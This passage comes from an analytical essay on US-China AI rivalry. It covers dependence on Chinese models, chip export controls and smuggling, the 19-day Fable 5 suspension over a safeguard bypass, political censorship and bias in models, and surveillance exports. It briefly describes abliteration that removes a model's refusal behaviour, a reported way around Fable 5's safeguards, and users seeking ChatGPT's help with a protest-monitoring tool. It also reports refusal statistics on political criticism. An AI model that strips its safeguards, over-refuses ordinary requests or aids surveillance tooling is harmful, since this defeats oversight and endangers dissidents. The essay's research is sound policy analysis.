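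The companies the committees investigated use Chinese models heavily. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb's customised versions of Alibaba's models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests, hosts and its assistant, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only when an outside developer recognised it.

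The same evidence suggests that the companies could stop using the Chinese models fairly easily. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but said it could drop most of the others almost immediately. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so China was earning no money from their use of the models. A six-month replacement is an inconvenience for a delivery company, and much quicker than the years phone companies needed to replace radio equipment. DoorDash's estimate may be optimistic, since it had an interest in reassuring Congress. A hospital or a power company would also need longer to test a replacement.

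The chairs' better argument is about the future. They warn that Chinese developers are running at a loss with state support, that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered keeping its most advanced models at home. They also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described China's approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which is some evidence of intent. But a company can keep running a model it has already downloaded, whatever its maker decides. If Beijing stopped Airbnb from getting the next version, Airbnb would have months to choose another supplier while its old model kept working.

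Dependence is a separate problem from misuse, though the report treats them together. It describes attacks on South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 by someone using a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Banning Chinese models from American offices wouldn't have stopped that attacker, who could have downloaded the model anyway. A hidden flaw or bias in a model is a better reason for caution, and hosting the model in America wouldn't remove it.

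The report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The bill of materials would have revealed the origin of Cursor's model. The American programme would address the cause of the dependence, since companies use Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and good enough.

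### Watching and cutting off

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article in *International Security* by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how a government can use a global network against the countries that depend on it. Such networks often grow around a few hubs because each new member wants to connect where most others already are, much as in Arthur's model. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

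Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. American officials used its records to track terrorist finance after 2001. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. European governments later set up a separate channel for trade with Iran, INSTEX, to get around new American sanctions. INSTEX completed one transaction before it closed in 2023.

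Both effects exist in AI. Anthropic was able to count the accounts that were copying its models because it could see what they asked, and it keeps data on customers' use of its Fable 5 model for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around its safeguards. A government with authority over such a company could demand similar records. The chokepoints are the makers of advanced chips and lithography machines, and companies that sell access to models that customers can't download. A foreign government can't monitor or shut off an open-weight model that runs on the user's own computers.

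For its part, China controls many of the raw materials essential for making chips, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. In October 2025 Beijing announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, then suspended them for a year after Trump met Xi at the end of that month. The United States and China can each harm the other by restricting exports, which limits the restrictions either will impose.

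### What chip controls have cost China

American chip controls are the longest test of denial in AI. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes how Nvidia responded to each new rule by designing a chip just inside it:

| Period | Main Nvidia chips legally sold to China | Arithmetic per chip (H100 = 1) | Estimated number bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 0.32 | 198,000 |
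| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 | 0.32 | 121,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | 1 | 116,000 |
| After October 2023, until April 2025 | H20 | 0.15 | 1.5 million |

The first controls did little. The H800, which they allowed, was as fast at arithmetic as the banned H100 and differed mainly in exchanging data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. The October 2023 rules were much tighter, but they still allowed the H20, which had enough fast memory to run trained models better than an H100.

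Chinese companies also got round the rules. ChinaTalk estimates that they had smuggled in about as much computing power as they had bought legally from abroad, and that they rented more than twice as much in foreign data centres. Smuggling is especially hard to measure. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. That would be enough for roughly a million H100s, more than double ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled computing power.

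Even so, the controls have held China back considerably. The Council on Foreign Relations, which favours them, calculated that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so those chips would have roughly doubled China's total of about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The immediate shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

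The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of the rental route. It bars data centres outside the United States from providing Chinese customers with significant computing power without an American licence. Such centres supplied about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that a future version of its model would probably take longer to train. Bankers paused a $480 million loan for a Malaysian data centre meant to serve ByteDance. Companies that want a rule changed have some reason to exaggerate such damage, but bad news also lowers the share prices of listed companies. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI, which may have to rent from their rivals, are likely to be the worst affected.

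Critics reply that denying China chips drives it to build substitutes. Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, links the controls to faster Chinese chip production and to innovations Chinese developers made because chips were scarce (*On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, 2025). But this link is a correlation, and China had been trying to replace foreign chips since well before 2022. The Council on Foreign Relations sees Huawei's weakness as proof that the controls work.

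Both could be right over different periods. In Arthur's terms, Nvidia's hold on China came from Chinese engineers writing for CUDA, and every company that switches makes Huawei's CANN software more useful to the next. Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025 but has now stopped shipping the H200 there, and Beijing has withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. By using its chokepoint, the United States has gained years in which China is short of chips, but it may also have weakened the lock-in by giving China's chip software the customers it needed.

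### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order restricted models rather than chips, and US allies lost access along with rivals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials acted because they had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the method minor and said that other public models could find the same software flaws without a bypass.

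Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It did so because many customers share the same cloud service, and the company had no practical way to tell which of them were foreign nationals (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

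Foreign governments had no influence over the decision. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among the organisations affected, and the EU had to negotiate with the White House to regain access. DW reported that the controls ended after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and deal with security risks proactively. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

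The direct harm was small, since users only had to go back to a slightly older model for 19 days. The episode is weak evidence of coercion, because Washington was worried about safeguards and wasn't demanding anything from Britain or the EU. But it is strong evidence that Washington can cut off access within hours, and that being an ally is no protection. Even if Washington withdrew every American model, foreign users could fall back on open-weight ones, which are usually four to nine months behind. Losing a supply of chips would take effect more slowly, because the chips a country already has keep running, but there is no free substitute to download.

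European politicians treated the withdrawal as a warning. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called it the "kill switch" made real, and Nolan quoted Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, as saying Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight. The EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing. Nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, though only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. According to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, many European companies resist buying local because they expect isolation to make them less efficient. A company may lose less from a 19-day cut-off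 than from years of using a worse supplier, but a government planning for a crisis with Washington could reasonably pay more for a supplier it controls.

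## Imposed values: tests of AI models and studies of surveillance exports

A foreign AI company that can cut off its customers could also influence them while they use its service. Warnings that the winner of the AI race would impose its values usually combine three claims. The first is that AI models carry their makers' politics to users abroad, which researchers can test by putting the same questions to many models. The second is that imported surveillance equipment helps governments repress their own citizens, which researchers can test with records of who bought the equipment and what they did next. The third, and most serious, is that the leading state would dictate how people in other countries live. No country has had that kind of lead in AI, so this claim rests on argument and older history.

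### How Chinese models answer questions about China

Chinese law requires AI companies to control political content. Since August 2023 their generative AI has had to uphold "core socialist values", and any service that could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. Most of the questions concerned events and people that the Chinese government has tried to hide. When the questions were in Chinese, the models refused to answer this often:

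| Model | Origin and year of test | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China, 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China, 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China, 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China, 2023 | 10% |
| Five models from OpenAI and Meta's Llama family | United States, 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 2.8% |

DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

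The two groups' refusal rates were much closer on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply refusing more of everything. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model tested that predated the 2023 rules, refused least. Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that the rules caused the refusals. Three of their four Chinese models are also now very old.

The American testing centre CAISI lists the Chinese Communist Party's talking points on each question and calculates the share that a model's answer supports, instead of counting refusals. In November 2025 it found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking supported about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. On an earlier, smaller set of questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 supported 12% in Chinese and 5% in English, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals,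 Warn Researchers*. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models did.

By these figures, people who use Chinese models in English or Spanish see much less propaganda than people who use them in Chinese. But CAISI tested only for Chinese narratives, so its results don't show whether American models repeat American ones. In the announcement by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

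Refusals have become a poor measure of censorship. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) compared three generations of one model family. The refusal rate on questions the Party considers sensitive fell from 25% to zero, while the slant of the answers rose to the top of Frank's scale. Another AI model did the scoring, and in Frank's tests AI judges found two to three times as much political evasion as human raters did, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

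A model's answers also depend on where it runs. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that DeepSeek's own app adds filters that interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. A company that runs the downloaded model on its own computers avoids those filters, but not whatever bias the model learned in training. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek's R1 differed clearly from a group of mostly Western models, but the version on Amazon's cloud service did not.

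### Removing the censorship

Companies can retrain an open-weight model to answer questions that its maker taught it to avoid. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained on factual answers about roughly 300 subjects that China censors. Perplexity reported that this version answered questions on those subjects and still reasoned as well as the original. Other developers have had similar results, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models*.

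A company can also train a new model on a Chinese model's answers, a method called distillation, without the new model inheriting the Chinese model's politics. CTGT, a San Francisco company, did this with DeepSeek's V4 Flash and compared the two models on 152 pairs of questions, with one question in each pair about China. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported that a DeepSeek model denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while CTGT's model answered that China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT tested only one pair of models, and it has an interest in the result because it sells models made by distillation.

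Hobbyists often use a cheaper but less effective method called "abliteration", which removes the internal signal that leads a model to refuse, and advertise the result as uncensored. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) tested a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next edited this way. It no longer refused any question about the 1989 crackdown, but it still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, in English and in both simplified and traditional Chinese. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament and has a stake in how models describe Taiwan, but *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found much the same. It tested models from ten companies, including some that other developers had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of the Party's framing.

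These findings are compatible with Perplexity's, because removing refusals makes a model answer from what it learned in training, while retraining changes what it has learned. Simple instructions can also change the answers. Four sentences of instructions brought the edited Qwen model to between +0.93 and +0.97 on Ko's scale, which runs from −1 for Beijing's position to +1 for Taipei's.

A company that knows about the bias can therefore correct much of it at little cost. The people most exposed are those who don't know they are using a Chinese model. Colville and colleagues point out that the licences often let developers keep quiet about the model underneath their product, as Cursor's maker did at first. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that Chinese systems embed the Party's ideology abroad "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger", and that the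 alignment is deepening (CNAS 2026). Frank's results support the claim of deepening alignment for one family of models. Kimi K2 Thinking is evidence against it, since it was as censored in Chinese as DeepSeek's most censored model but less so in English.

### What American models carry

AI models reflect their makers' politics in other countries too. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages. They then asked each model, in a new conversation, to rate how favourable its description was. This method avoids asking models for their opinions, which they may give inconsistently. Chinese models were especially harsh on critics of China. Western models were relatively favourable to people known for supporting human rights, equality and minorities.

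American models also differed from one another, with Google's Gemini among the most progressive. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chat models and found most of them left of centre. Modest retraining could move a model to a chosen political position. In July 2025 Trump also tried to influence models' politics by ordering federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Beijing has much stronger control because it decides which models companies may offer to the public.

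American models also carry Chinese propaganda. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched an open collection of web text that developers use for training. More than 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents closely matched news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents were on known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of them in the collection.

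Waight and colleagues then tested how such text affects a model by further training Llama 2, an American model originally trained on little Chinese, on 6,400 scripted news articles. When asked about China's government in Chinese, the retrained model gave more favourable answers than the original almost 80% of the time. They could not run this experiment on commercial models, so they compared those models' answers in Chinese and English. Osmonbekov (2026), in the Fortune article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that the Chinese answer was more favourable 88% of the time for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o, where 50% would mean no difference. Some of that gap could exist because ordinary Chinese writers are more positive about China. The retraining experiment is better evidence that propaganda contributes, because scripted articles changed the model more than other Chinese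 text did.

Ko found that a model from Nvidia gave a 91% probability to "yes" when asked in the simplified characters of mainland China whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. When the same question was written in the traditional characters of Taiwan, the probability was 6%. In a sample of 740,000 web documents, texts about Taiwan in simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as texts in traditional characters.

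The Chinese state therefore influences American models by filling the Chinese-language internet with its own text and deleting other people's. It does this without owning the models or leading in AI, so stopping Chinese companies from reaching the frontier would not end that influence.

Companies' caution can have a similar effect. Osmonbekov also describes tests by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Working from Australia, the board asked ten models, nearly all American, to write criticism of political leaders. They refused 34% of the time when the leader's country restricts speech and 14% when it doesn't. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and produced all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, which suggests that other companies could avoid the problem.

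### Whether biased answers change opinions

A biased model influences people's values only if it persuades them. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate a chatbot for three rounds about either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. The chatbot always argued against the participant's view. Some participants read that it was an American model called DiscoveryAI and others that it was a Chinese model called ZhengheAI, but the chatbot was always OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants expected the "Chinese" model to be less honest and less well-meaning, yet it changed their opinions about as much as the "American" one.

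In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. Warning them that the model was biased against their party reduced its influence by 28%. A label that gives only a model's nationality would probably protect people less than such a warning, and neither would protect them completely.

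These experiments show that a chatbot can shift opinions when someone instructs it to argue, which is different from leaving things out when a user asks about Taiwan. Participants in both had only a short conversation, so the results don't show the effect of a year of slightly slanted answers. Many uses of Chinese models, such as answering an Airbnb guest's question about late check-in, also give little opportunity for propaganda. The risk is larger for students and journalists who use a model to learn about China, and would be larger still if AI replaced search engines and newspapers for most people.

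### Who buys Chinese surveillance equipment

The claim about repression abroad concerns cameras, facial recognition and internet filters more than chatbots. CNAS (2023) told a congressional commission that China was pioneering "a new brand of digital authoritarianism at home and abroad". In a 2019 index, the political scientist Steven Feldstein counted 75 countries that used AI surveillance. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. About half of liberal democracies used such systems, a higher share than among closed autocracies, so using them doesn't show that a government is repressive.

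In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a 2023 working paper, the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman used trade data to find that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial recognition from China, but not from the United States. These countries were especially likely to do so in years of domestic unrest, and their political institutions tended to get worse around the same time. The timing doesn't prove that the cameras caused the decline, because a government preparing to crack down has reason to buy cameras and will usually also arrest opponents and close newspapers.

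The effect of surveillance exports seems to depend on the type of government that receives them. Carter and Carter (2024) studied transfers of Huawei technology to African countries. They found that digital repression increased afterwards in autocracies but found no effect in democracies, where courts and laws offer more protection. They repeated the analysis with different definitions of autocracy and different statistical methods. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that many buyers of Chinese surveillance technology were already ranked "not free", though Ecuador and South Africa were not.

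Individual countries fit the same pattern:

- **Uganda.** AidData's *Don’t let China and Russia export digital censorship* reports that the government has used Chinese-supplied technology to monitor the opposition and civil society. President Yoweri Museveni had already been in power for decades.
- **Ecuador.** From 2011 the government installed a Chinese-built camera network, and the domestic intelligence agency also received its footage. A new president abolished that agency in 2018, and the country remained a democracy.
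- **Serbia.** Belgrade installed Huawei cameras, but public opposition made the government withdraw draft laws on facial recognition in 2021 and 2022.
- **Myanmar.** After the army took power in 2021, two foreign phone companies sold their local businesses to firms with military links. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts at least 85 internet shutdowns there in 2024. The army's surveillance drones, phone-cracking devices and hacking software came from Israeli, European and American makers, according to the New York Times.

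Chinese companies sell censorship systems as well as cameras. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* discusses a large leak in September 2025 from the developers of China's internet controls. It showed that one developer, Geedge Networks, had sold filtering systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. Pakistan had earlier used equipment from Sandvine, a Canadian company. If Chinese suppliers disappeared, governments like these would probably look for others, though they might pay more for a worse product.

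The evidence supports a limited version of the claim. Chinese equipment makes some repressive governments better at repression, which seriously harms the people who live under them. There is much less evidence that it makes free countries unfree.

### The parallel with hopes for the internet

Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, internet governance scholars quoted in ChinAI, doubt that China can spread authoritarian rule by exporting internet infrastructure. They compare the idea to the earlier American belief that the internet would spread democracy. In 2000 Bill Clinton joked that China's attempt to control the internet was like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall, but China succeeded, and the internet did not liberate Russia or Iran either. Yoo and Mueller argue that a more tightly controlled internet is just as unlikely to increase repression by governments that are not already authoritarian.

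Erie and Streinz (2021), in *The Beijing Effect*, also question whether China exports its values along with its infrastructure. They put more weight on demand, because many governments want control over data inside their borders and Chinese companies sell the means to get it.

The parallel with the internet is useful but inexact, because dissidents could use the internet too and rulers had to work to control it, whereas police forces buy surveillance systems that opposition parties can't use. Yoo and Mueller's argument also leaves out weak democracies, whose leaders may want more power but lack the means to take it. Such a government might be able to keep opponents out of office with tools that would have little effect in a country with strong courts. The trade data give most reason to worry about these weak democracies.

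### Rulers who need fewer enforcers

Anthropic's argument that AI could end rulers' dependence on human enforcers is the strongest reason to think future surveillance will differ from today's. Rulers have always needed police to watch people and soldiers to suppress them, and both can refuse. In October 1989, the East German security forces let a huge protest in Leipzig go ahead, and the government fell within months. In May of the same year, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing and went to prison for it. Other commanders obeyed, so the need for enforcers limits rulers but doesn't always stop them.

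AI could replace the people who carry out a state's surveillance before it could replace its soldiers. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people, or one for every 180. If each of those 16 million people sent 50 messages a day, averaging 30 tokens each, an AI model would have to read 24 billion tokens a day, which would cost $2,400 at ten cents per million tokens. Replacing soldiers is much harder, because arresting a crowd takes people or very capable robots. But better surveillance can reduce the need for soldiers by finding the organisers before a crowd forms. *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 study of China by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, found that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests.

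All of this affects the ruler's own citizens first. A government already has their identity records, their phone networks and the power to arrest them, and it has none of these for people in other countries. It also doesn't need the world's best AI to read their messages. A model eight months or even two years behind the frontier can do that, so an American lead would do little to protect people in China from this kind of surveillance. A shortage of chips might limit more demanding uses, such as following millions of people on video all day.

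Automated repression could reach people in other countries in two ways. Their own government could adopt the system, in which case the power would belong mainly to that government, though the supplier might gain leverage by threatening to switch it off. Otherwise, the leading state would have to take control of the country by force, and its AI lead would have to make this possible even if the country had nuclear weapons or allies. The leading state would also have to want to run other people's lives, not just win concessions from their governments. The Soviet Union did want this in Eastern Europe after 1945, and it needed an occupying army, loyal local parties and police, and invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. When Moscow made clear in 1989 that its troops would not step in again, the governments it had installed collapsed. Capable enough AI might reduce the number of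 people such control requires, but the leading state would still have to gain control first.

A government can watch and threaten emigrants online without controlling the country where they live. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, apparently from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to fix the code of a tool for monitoring social media. The users said the tool sent Chinese security services reports on protests in Western countries. OpenAI thought the tool ran on a version of Meta's Llama model.
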